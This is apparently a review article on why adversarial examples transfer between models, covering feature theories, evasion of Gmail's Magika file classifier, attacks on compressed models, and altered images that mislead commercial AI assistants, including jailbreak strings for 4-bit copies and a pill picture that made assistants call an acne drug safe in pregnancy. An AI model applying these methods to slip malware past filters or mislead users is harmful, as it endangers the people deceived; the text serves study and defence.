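A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change possible within a set limit, and non-robust otherwise. A non-robust feature might be a faint texture that is common in photographs of cats and easy to erase. Because training rewards only accuracy, a classifier will use such a texture as readily as ears or a tail. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably both learn the texture,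 and erasing it will then mislead both.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For every training image, the researchers picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and changed the label to match. A dog that the network now classified as a cat still looked like a dog to a person, but its label said "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Although nearly every label in its training data looked wrong to a person, the new network classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

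In a stricter version, each class always moved to the same wrong class, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would consistently give the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five other network designs on the stricter dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is their most direct evidence about transfer, though five designs is a small sample.

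*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the main objection to the shared-features explanation by building attacks that don't use shared features. The method searches for an image that fools one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still classify it correctly. These images fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks fooled the chosen network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1%. A network trained on the non-transferring images with their wrong labels learned nothing useful from them, classifying only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly.

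Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's images don't transfer and that models can't learn to classify ordinary images from them, as their account of transfer would predict. Their reply seems right. Nakkiran's objection refutes the paper's title if it is taken literally, but it strengthens the evidence for a link between shared features and transfer. It doesn't identify those features, because his method removes anything the other ten networks respond to.

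In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) raised the narrower objection that the altered images might also contain faint traces of features people recognise. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to these traces. The objection applies to the random-label experiment, but such traces can't easily explain the results of the stricter one, where recognisable features point to the wrong class.

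Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of attack is by checking whether successful attacks on one network also changed the output of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. At ε = 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks had hardly any effect on the other four, but at 8/255 that share fell to 0.2%. Larger budgets therefore help transfer by making non-transferring attacks rarer, as well as by moving the input further past the boundary. Crawford and colleagues also built non-transferring attacks like Nakkiran's and found that flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the images restored the correct answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary attacks survived these changes about 95% of the time. That would explain why attackers get better transfer by randomly transforming the image during the search.

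### When features overlap inside the network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, and changing one feature also changes others. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects until the network's answer changes. Two networks whose features overlap in the same way will fail on the same inputs.

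In one study, small networks were trained on artificial data, with evidence about many classes forced through a narrow layer. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, the rate was 33%. Correlations across all the classes led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and the rate reached 98%. When the layer was wide enough to keep all the classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

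Networks trained on real photographs also developed similar overlaps across different random initializations, but the transfer rates were measured on the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues say superposition is enough to cause this weakness, but they don't claim it is always the cause.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

All these accounts must also explain why some attacks don't transfer. In 2024, two groups, one of them Schaeffer and colleagues, independently reported that images built to jailbreak one vision-language model hardly ever worked on others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to where the attack enters. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive the same kind of input, but attacks on a model's internal representation usually can't because each model has its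 own.

Their argument starts with a network that computes a list of H numbers, φ(x), and combines them with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the same information in different coordinates. An invertible matrix Q converts between the two, and the second network's weights compensate for the change:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x),  w̃ = Qᵀ w

Its output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · Q Q⁻¹ φ(x) = w · φ(x), the same as the first network's for every x, so any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

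Suppose the attacker instead adds a perturbation δ to the internal numbers. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. The attack does the same damage only if these changes are equal, and they generally aren't. In two dimensions, for example, the first network might represent evidence for "dog" in the first number and the second network in the second. An attack that lowers the first number would leave the second network's output unchanged.

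To see how bad the mismatch usually is, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation (or reflection). With a budget on its length, the strongest δ points along w, and the share of the damage that carries over is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R is one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its average is zero. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and are all alike on average, so each averages 1/H. The expected transfer is therefore 0 and its variance is 1/H.

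With H = 4,096, the width of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, the attack typically has about 1.2% of its original effect on the second network, and half the time it pushes that network the wrong way. The chance that the effect exceeds 10% in either direction is less than three in a billion. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the chance of strong transfer shrinks exponentially with H, but the typical size of the effect shrinks only as 1/√H. They describe the harm itself as shrinking exponentially, which overstates the decline in its typical size.

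The first half of the proof doesn't explain transfer, because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function and therefore share every input attack. Real models agree only on most ordinary inputs, and a theory of transfer has to explain why they also agree on altered ones. The second half is more informative because it shows that models can behave identically without sharing internal attacks.

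The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Pixel perturbations built for one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations added to internal layers transferred much less well, although a few built for an early layer transferred to some extent.

One test on language models used soft prompts, lists of freely adjustable numbers fed to a model in place of word embeddings. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on independently developed models of the same width. They did work across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, the original and 12 fine-tuned checkpoints. The internal representations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. However, the soft prompts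 varied a lot in strength from run to run, and the 13 versions have nearly everything in common, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of aligned representations.

When text jailbreaks built on two vision-language models at a time were tried on 14 others, without any image, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Rates tended to be higher when the models contained the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

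### Are images really internal perturbations?

Gupta and colleagues treat text as the true input of a vision-language model and compare an image to a brain implant. In the designs they studied, a projector converts the image encoder's embeddings into a form the language model can use. The language model does receive the image as a set of internal numbers.

However, the attacker changes pixels, and the paper defines a change made before φ as an attack on the input. If two projectors turn the same picture into unrelated numbers, the two systems compute different functions of the picture, which is a good reason for an attack to fail. The proof deals with a different case, in which the functions are identical and only the internal coordinates differ.

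One of Gupta and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. They skipped the image encoder and projector and optimised noise directly on the numbers entering the language model. This is a representation attack by any definition, yet it transferred. They conclude that the language models were similar enough internally for the attack to transfer, and that the projectors had been blocking the image attacks. That is plausible, but it means transfer depends on how well the models match between the point of attack and the output, not on whether the attack counts as input or internal.

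Poor optimisation may also partly explain why earlier image attacks failed to transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes those failures to a jagged error surface that made the images overfit their surrogate model, and reports much better transfer after smoothing it. Liu and colleagues' ensemble attacks had already worked on GPT-4o, using altered images that change what a model recognises in them rather than which requests it refuses. The brain-implant comparison helps explain projectors, but it doesn't show that image attacks transfer poorly in general. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with this kind of projector.

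### Where the explanations disagree

Gradient alignment is compatible with all the other accounts because it measures how similarly two models respond but doesn't explain the similarity. The other accounts lead to different predictions about what would stop transfer.

If non-robust features in the data are the cause, removing them should help. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on the new images produced a noticeably more robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues found that this protection was limited. At ε = 8/255, their version of such a classifier got 2.0% of attacked images right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks still used non-robust features, which the classifier had apparently reconstructed from the cleaned images. What counts as a feature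 therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

This result fits more easily with superposition, which predicts that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other patterns it overlaps with. If so, giving a network more room to represent patterns should reduce its weaknesses even if the training data stay the same, which the data-based account gives no particular reason to expect.

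Adversarial training offers another test because it discourages a model from using non-robust features. Models hardened this way should share fewer weaknesses with ordinary ones, and they might also come to resemble each other because they have fewer features to choose from. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports this pattern. The parts of an image to which a model was most sensitive barely overlapped between two ordinary classifiers, or between an ordinary and a hardened one, but they overlapped consistently among hardened classifiers, even of different designs. Transfer followed the same pattern, and among hardened models plain PGD did about as well as OPS, the strongest attack in the earlier benchmark table. Awad and colleagues likewise found that hardened models concentrate on the same meaningful regions of a picture, which helps explain why a hardened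 surrogate works best against a hardened target.

A developer selling many copies of a product could rotate the internal coordinates of each copy differently and adjust the weights to compensate, so that every copy gave the same answers as before. The argument of Gupta and colleagues implies that an attack on one copy's internal numbers would then almost certainly fail on the next, but an altered picture or prompt would work on all of them as well as before. To stop an input attack from working on every copy, the copies would have to give different answers to at least some inputs.

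## How different must a deployed model be before the attack fails?

No fixed amount of difference guarantees that an attack will fail. An attack that fools one model will fool an exact copy, and usually a copy whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Retraining the model from scratch makes a single attempt much less reliable, but an attacker can recover most of that reliability by training more surrogates, the stand-in models used to develop the attack. When the models differ more than that, success depends on what the surrogate and the target have in common, such as their design or training data.

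### Identical weights: Gmail's file classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies the easiest case for an attacker, where the deployed model is identical to a public one. Gmail first scans attachments for signatures of known malware. One or more classifiers then identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs, because running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow. One of these classifiers is Magika, a small convolutional network that Google also releases for free. At the time, Gmail used the same weights as the public version, so anyone could compute exact gradients for this part of Gmail's defences.

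If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF goes to a scanner that doesn't check for PDF malware, so the attacker does not have to fool the malware scanner itself. Magika's developers had said publicly that it was not built to resist attack, but Gmail adopted it because it recognised many file types more accurately than the older rule-based tools.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large it is, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers, most of them at Google, searched for changes to those bytes that would mislead it, using greedy coordinate gradient, the method first used to find jailbreak strings. They tested 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. When they could alter any byte, five changes misled Magika 90% of the time.

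Many files would no longer open after such changes. For seven common formats, including PDF, Word, ZIP and JavaScript, the researchers therefore altered only bytes that do not affect how the file works, such as those in comments and file names. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with thirteen changes and always worked with more. The researchers confirmed for only some of the files that the malware still ran.

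These figures measure how often Magika was wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. The evidence for the whole system is a single malicious PDF, which the researchers sent, with Gmail's permission, to a second account of their own. It arrived, but they had to prepare it carefully:

- They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, so the signature scan was not really tested.
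- They removed the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that extension to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decided. Gmail blocks .exe files outright.
- They altered the file further to fool older file-type tools.

The PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the extension to open it.

Gmail has since changed its model, but other organisations may still be exposed. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month. Anyone who uses the public weights to route suspicious files gives attackers the same access they once had to Gmail's classifier.

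### Retraining and the defence Google chose

The simplest fix is to retrain the model with a different random seed and keep the new weights private. In Nasr and colleagues' test, attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time against such a model, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's weights. This protection is weak because Magika's design is public and an attacker can collect similar files to train surrogate models. The attack worked noticeably better when built on two surrogates instead of one, and with many surrogates it worked nearly as well as a direct attack on the target.

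Changing the network's design lowered the success rate further, as did hiding exactly which bytes the model reads. But the success rate rose above 90% again when the researchers trained up to 4,096 surrogates that each read slightly different parts of the file. An attacker who could send test files to the service could narrow down the hidden positions and so need fewer surrogates.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it used 10-byte attacks, and to below 90% when it used 15-byte attacks. Attacks that changed more bytes than those used in training still succeeded almost every time.

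The researchers also tried "similarity unpairing", a defence from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022). The developer fine-tunes the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's, because attacks transfer when the two models' gradients align. The defence reduced accuracy only slightly, but attackers who trained their own unpaired models bypassed it.

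Google finally chose to scramble the input with a secret key. The defended model applies one round of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, to a file's bytes before reading them. The round substitutes and mixes the bytes within blocks of 16, and the model learns to classify the scrambled files. An attacker can train surrogates the same way but has to guess the key, so each surrogate learns from differently scrambled files.

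Each network learns from its own scrambled bytes, so two networks can give the same answers on ordinary files and different answers on altered ones. This training probably explains the difference from the rotated internal coordinates in the previous section, which could not stop an input attack because every copy still gave the same answers.

An attacker with 512 surrogates succeeded against this defence only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Some of those successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since random changes to many bytes also caused errors. One round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would hide the bytes better, but they also reduce accuracy by destroying patterns the classifier uses.

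The defence may be weaker than the 50-byte figure suggests. Changes to a malware file don't have to be small to go unnoticed, because people don't look at its bytes the way they look at a photograph. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes in their first 2,048 bytes, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could change more bytes. The defence also depends on keeping the key and the weights secret, which is realistic on Google's servers but much harder on a phone, where the key would have to be stored alongside the model.

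### Compressed copies on phones and cameras

Phones and cameras often run a smaller version of a model that a company trained on its servers. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each number in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, and pruning shrinks it by setting the least important weights to zero. Both methods start from the trained model, so the compressed copy is likely to inherit most of the original's weaknesses.

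Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured how much survives compression in two small networks that read brain signals and identify which movement a person is imagining. They used this ratio:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

An efficiency of 1 means the transferred attack does as much damage as one built on the target itself. One 8-bit model classified 57.4% of unaltered signals correctly. An attack built on the full-precision original reduced this to 22.8%, and one built on the 8-bit model itself reduced it to 22.6%, so the efficiency was about 0.99. Across both networks and in both directions, efficiency was between 0.98 and 1.00 for 8-bit copies. For copies with half their weights removed, it was between 0.90 and 0.96.

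The gradients followed the same pattern. Their cosine similarity with the original model's gradients was above 0.99 for the 8-bit copies and between 0.90 and 0.92 for the pruned ones. The researchers also ran the 8-bit models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices, where their predictions matched the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases.

Earlier experiments suggested that quantisation protects a model. In one of them, a query attack reduced a full-precision image classifier's accuracy from 88% to 6%, but reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy only to 82%. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, think the 8-bit model was just harder to search. Rounding makes the output change in steps, so a small change to the input may have no visible effect, and the attacker can't tell which direction to try next.

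Huckelberry and colleagues got around the 8-bit model's step-like output by labelling 50,000 images with the model and training a full-precision surrogate on those labels. Attacks built on this surrogate cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and a full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%. Quantisation had hidden the weakness without removing it, much as defensive distillation did in 2016. The attack hurt both versions about equally, although the paper describes it as specific to quantised hardware. Quantisation made a clearer difference to rival attacks that use the model's confidence scores, which did much worse on the 8-bit version. Two attacks that use only the final label still cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 13% or less, but they need thousands of queries for each image.

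Collecting the 50,000 labels would take half an hour to 3.4 hours on three small commercial circuit boards. The attacker would need temporary physical access to one device and a way to feed images into it, bypassing the camera. On a simpler task, detecting whether a picture contains a person, the attack lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by only 10 to 13 percentage points.

Compression can weaken an attack more than this. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which change one area of a picture strongly instead of changing every pixel slightly. One type of patch fooled a vision transformer about 92% of the time at 32 bits and 62% at 8 bits. *SRAF* (2025) studied prompts that make a language model give a preset reply, so that its owner can recognise stolen copies. Prompts built on the original model almost never worked on copies that had been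 pruned by removing whole groups of weights. Getting one exact reply is a targeted attack, which is harder to transfer anyway, but heavy pruning clearly can stop an attack built on a model from working on its copy.

### Fooling the copy but not the original

An attacker can also exploit the small differences that compression creates. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, compared three image classifiers with their 8-bit copies. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, but on 6% to 8% of ordinary photographs one version was right and the other wrong. Their attack, DIVA, looks for an altered image x′ that widens this gap by maximising

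p_original(y | x′) − c · p_compressed(y | x′)

Here each p is the probability a model gives to the correct label y, and c is the weight the attack puts on fooling the compressed copy. When the attacker had access to both models, DIVA fooled the 8-bit copy and left the original correct on 92% to 97% of images. For pruned copies, the rate was 98% to 100%. An attacker who had only the 8-bit copy and trained a stand-in for the original succeeded 71% to 96% of the time, and an attacker with neither model's weights succeeded 30% to 77% of the time.

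A DIVA attack would be hard to investigate because engineers usually check problems on the original model, where a DIVA image would produce a normal result. Hao and colleagues also cite a Facebook estimate that its models run on more than 2,000 different chips, which may require thousands of compressed versions.

DIVA searches for inputs on which the original model and its compressed copy disagree, so its success does not show that compression stops ordinary attacks. When the researchers ran plain PGD on the 8-bit copies, it fooled them more than 98% of the time, and for 30% to 51% of the images it fooled only the copy. Roughly half to 70% of the successful images therefore fooled the original too. That share is lower than the brain-signal results would suggest, although those compared overall accuracy and did not count the inputs that fooled both models.

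*Jagged Robustness* (2026) sets up the same kind of attack for language models. The goal is to find a single string of text that can be added to many different harmful requests to make a 4-bit copy comply while the full model still refuses. A developer who tested only the full model for jailbreaks would miss such a string.

Compressed copies can also endanger the model they came from. Once a company puts one on customers' phones, an attacker can extract it and use it as a surrogate for the larger model on the company's servers. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* found that this makes the server model significantly easier to attack, and recommends treating any server model as insecure once its compact version is public.

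### Different designs and different data

Companies that build their own models may still use the same network design or training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tested which matters more for transfer, using 60 detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. The detectors combined six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. The researchers altered 2,000 manipulated images, with ε at 8/255, to make them pass as real.

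The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, and CW-EOT, which optimises each image over small random rotations, shifts, size changes and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the surrogate and target shared one characteristic, with the others held fixed.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
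| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

How different a deployed model must be depends on the attack. CW-EOT may gain more from shared data because its random transformations remove patterns that depend on the surrogate's exact filters and keep those that many networks learn from the same data. The study did not test this explanation. It also trained each combination only once, so some differences between individual detectors may be due to chance.

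Across all pairs of different detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%. An attacker with many surrogates could do far better. For an average of 64.5% of pictures, at least one altered version from either attack fooled the target, after the researchers excluded surrogates that had the target's exact design or were trained on all the deepfakes used to train it.

That figure is an upper limit, because a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version to use. The surrogates could also share the target's pretraining, the factor that helped CW-EOT most. Many developers start from the same few public pretrained networks, so their products may share weaknesses even if they otherwise differ.

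### Models that are not neural networks

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues fooled decision trees with images built to fool neural networks, but those trees took raw pixels as input. Older vision systems often summarise the image before classifying it. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), for example, divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. This discards a lot of fine detail, which might include the changes an attack relies on.

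*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks built on VGG16, a convolutional network, also reduced the accuracy of four classical classifiers that used HOG features. With ε at 4/255, the one-step gradient sign attack cut their accuracy by between 17% and 59% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same attack cut the accuracy of AlexNet, another neural network, by 14%. Averaging edge strengths over larger areas helped, but even with the best settings, the strongest classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 60%.

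The one-step attack did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details that VGG16 uses but HOG discards, while the one-step attack disturbs the edges that HOG keeps. The one-step attack also did better than PGD against AlexNet, so ordinary overfitting to the surrogate probably explains part of the difference.

The size of the drop is less certain than these numbers suggest. The researchers used only one dataset and one surrogate, and they tested the classifiers on their training images. With one set of HOG features, the strongest classifier scored 74% on those images but only 33% in cross-validation, which tests a model on images left out of its training. Much of its accuracy on the training images therefore came from memorisation, which even a change not designed to fool the classifier might disrupt. The researchers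 did not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength.

The reported similarity between the original and altered images is also oddly low. It averages 0.83 at ε = 8/255, on a scale where 1 means that one image is just a brighter or darker version of the other. A change that small should leave a typical photograph above 0.99, so the researchers either calculated the similarity differently or altered the images more than they intended. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on hand-designed features as a defence, but it can't show that classical systems are more vulnerable to these attacks than neural networks.

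## Do altered images fool several commercial AI assistants at once?

The same altered picture can fool several commercial assistants if the attacker only wants them to misread it. In tests published in 2026, researchers altered pictures using only free image encoders, and the same pictures misled assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, often more than half the time. Pictures meant to make an assistant obey requests it should refuse have transferred much less well.

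### One picture for the user, another for the assistant

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an old method to show how little skill an attacker needs. They used standard PGD to push each image's embeddings in several public CLIP models toward those of another picture or a few words of text. They ran 15,000 steps per image, applying random transformations along the way, and usually limited the perturbation to ε = 8/255. They then showed the images to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of Gemini. The attack used no information about the weights or design of any of these models.

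Training an assistant to be honest and to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because the assistant honestly reports what it misperceives in the altered image. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering", since the user receives a false claim as the judgement of a trusted assistant.

To plan an attack, they first ask what someone could achieve by secretly swapping the picture for any other. Even a perfect swap can't make an assistant with web access claim that a living celebrity died today, because no picture makes that the honest answer. But an attacker could post a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, swap in a photograph of Elon Musk, and ask "who is it?" The assistant would correctly name Musk, and anyone reading the headline would wrongly conclude that he had died. An altered image can do no better than a perfect swap, so this thought experiment sets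 an upper limit on what the attack can achieve.

### Historical photographs and a box of pills

In the first large test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to make models associate them with the words "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic. The table also gives the results of a second test, on faces.

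| Model | Historical photographs called fake (%) | Face: attacker's chosen person named (%) | Face: real person not named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | – | – |

Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview received the photographs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the faces. For seven of the eight photographs, each of the six models gave the wrong answer at least once in five tries, so a single file can mislead all of them, though not every time.

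Some of these answers may be reactions to visible noise left by the manipulation. An assistant that calls the moon landing photograph fake may have detected that noise rather than responded to the hidden "fake news" target. In another test, the assistants could tell which of two pictures had been tampered with, and they pointed to visible noise as the evidence. The reported rates do not separate the two explanations, though a user who trusts the answer is misinformed either way. A fair control would apply equally strong changes aimed at an unrelated target.

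The noise can't explain the result for a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered it to resemble Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and asked assistants whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. GPT 5.4, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Llama each said yes in all five tries. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. This is the study's clearest case of one picture fooling several assistants at once, but it is a single example and needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

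### Why hiding a face is easier than replacing it

For the second test, the researchers made 90 images by altering photographs of ten public figures so that models would mistake each person for each of the other nine in turn. The test used only four models because GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people. The four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%.

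The gap arises because hiding a face is easier than replacing it with a particular other person's. To hide a face, the attacker only has to move its embedding away from the region the model associates with that person, and almost any direction that works across the surrogates will do. To replace the face, the attacker has to move the embedding close to one other person's, in an encoder the attacker has never examined. This requires CLIP and the assistant's encoder to represent the fine details that distinguish one celebrity from another in similar ways. The untargeted rate also counts any reply without the right name, including "I don't know", and any face the model would not have named even unaltered.

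Targeted success depended heavily on the perturbation budget. It was close to zero on all four models at ε = 4/255, and much higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. More steps also helped, but most of the gain came in the first 10,000. Swaps between people of the same gender worked more often than swaps across genders, but ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and pose and camera angle may explain some of the difference.

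### Why visible text gets in the way

Modern assistants read text in images well, so an attacker has to overcome the information in the text as well as the picture. Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of a news article about a drug arrest and altered only the photograph in it to resemble Elon Musk. The attack failed on every model. When they altered the whole screenshot, including the text, Grok 4.2 and Qwen named Musk every time.

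The result still depended on how the question was worded. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, found the full article on the web and gave the right name. Pictures of medicine boxes posed a similar problem, so they needed the larger budget, and the replies still often mentioned the original text.

The text in a screenshot does not reliably prevent misidentification, though. A second screenshot named the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and reported his death. Every model except Llama still identified the man as Musk in every attempt. GPT 5.4 and Claude did so even though they had declined to name anyone in the article about the arrest.

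### Product recommendations and hand-picked pictures

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models for shopping advice. Shown a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, all the models recommended the Casio. After the researchers altered the image of the $50 watch to resemble a $10,000 Rolex, all of them recommended the $50 watch. An attacker can also make a competitor's product look worse. When the researchers altered an image of an Apple Watch to resemble a toy made of candy, most models switched to a Samsung watch they had previously ranked lower. This needed only ε = 4/255, the budget at which face swaps almost never worked, probably because the picture just had to look less appealing rather than match anything exactly.

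These are single demonstrations with sources and targets that the researchers picked by hand. The researchers say their success rates are lower bounds, because an attacker can test many variants in private and post only one that works. That is right for an attacker who is free to choose among pictures, such as someone who wants a fake endorsement of a miracle cure and can try fifty of them.

The success rates would probably be lower for a picture and a target chosen at random, and attackers cannot always choose both freely. A seller has to use a picture of the actual product, and someone who wants to smear a particular person has to use that person's face as either the starting picture or the target. The face test is more informative than the shopping examples because it used every pairing of its ten people, but the researchers still chose those ten.

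Users can also notice the attacks. The changes are sometimes visible in a high-resolution image, even at 4/255 or 8/255. A long answer may also mention things that are not in the picture, as when Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling". An attacker who controls the question can reduce that risk by asking for a one-sentence answer.

### Larger tests with random targets

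In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided hand-picked pairs by matching 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 randomly sampled targets. They tested 24 models, including ten leading commercial models. Like Yuan and colleagues, they measured success by comparing the assistant's descriptions of the altered picture and the target. The table gives success rates, in percent, for six of the commercial models at three budgets.

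| Model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |

These averages do not show how often the same image fools several assistants. If GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all received the same 1,000 images at 16/255, at least 25% of the images fooled all four. The attack failed on 22.8% of images for GPT, 18.4% for Claude, 19.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for Grok, so it failed on at least one assistant for at most 74.6% of the images. The share that fooled all four can be no higher than 77%, the success rate on GPT, which was the lowest of the four. If success on each assistant were independent of the others, the share would be about 44%. Images that fool one model are usually more likely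 to fool another, so the true share is probably above 44%.

Nie and colleagues improved on earlier attacks by making better use of the same surrogates. Most attacks match only the final output of each CLIP encoder, but theirs matches the last several layers, randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the search, and penalises perturbations that work much better on one surrogate than on another. An earlier method called M-Attack, using the same three encoders, had fooled GPT 5.4 only 29.1% of the time, so GPT 5.4 had looked fairly robust mainly because the attack was weak.

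Altering the pictures also reduced accuracy on specific questions about them, from 60.7% to 16.1% across six assistants. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a high reasoning setting, and more reasoning brought no consistent improvement on Claude Opus 4.8 either. Reasoning starts from what the encoder has already passed on, so even careful reasoning can lead to the wrong description.

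### The assistants of late 2026

The newest assistants with published results are GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues tested them in November with 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026). They trained a small network to produce a perturbation directly, then used its output as the starting point for a gradient attack on five public encoders. At ε = 16/255, the attack made GPT-6.1 Sol describe the target picture 36.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 50.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 72.1%. On ObjectNet, another photo collection, the rates fell to 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%.

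These rates are lower than those of Nie and colleagues, but that doesn't mean the newer assistants are harder to fool. Both studies tested an older attack called MPCAttack. It succeeded 80% of the time against the open model Qwen3-VL and 85% against InternVL 3.5 in the test by Nie and colleagues, but only 56% and 52% against models with the same names in the test by Shahgir and colleagues. The two studies used different pictures, and Shahgir and colleagues gave MPCAttack three surrogates where Nie and colleagues gave it five. Differences this large between studies could easily hide a change from one generation of assistants to the next, or be mistaken for one.

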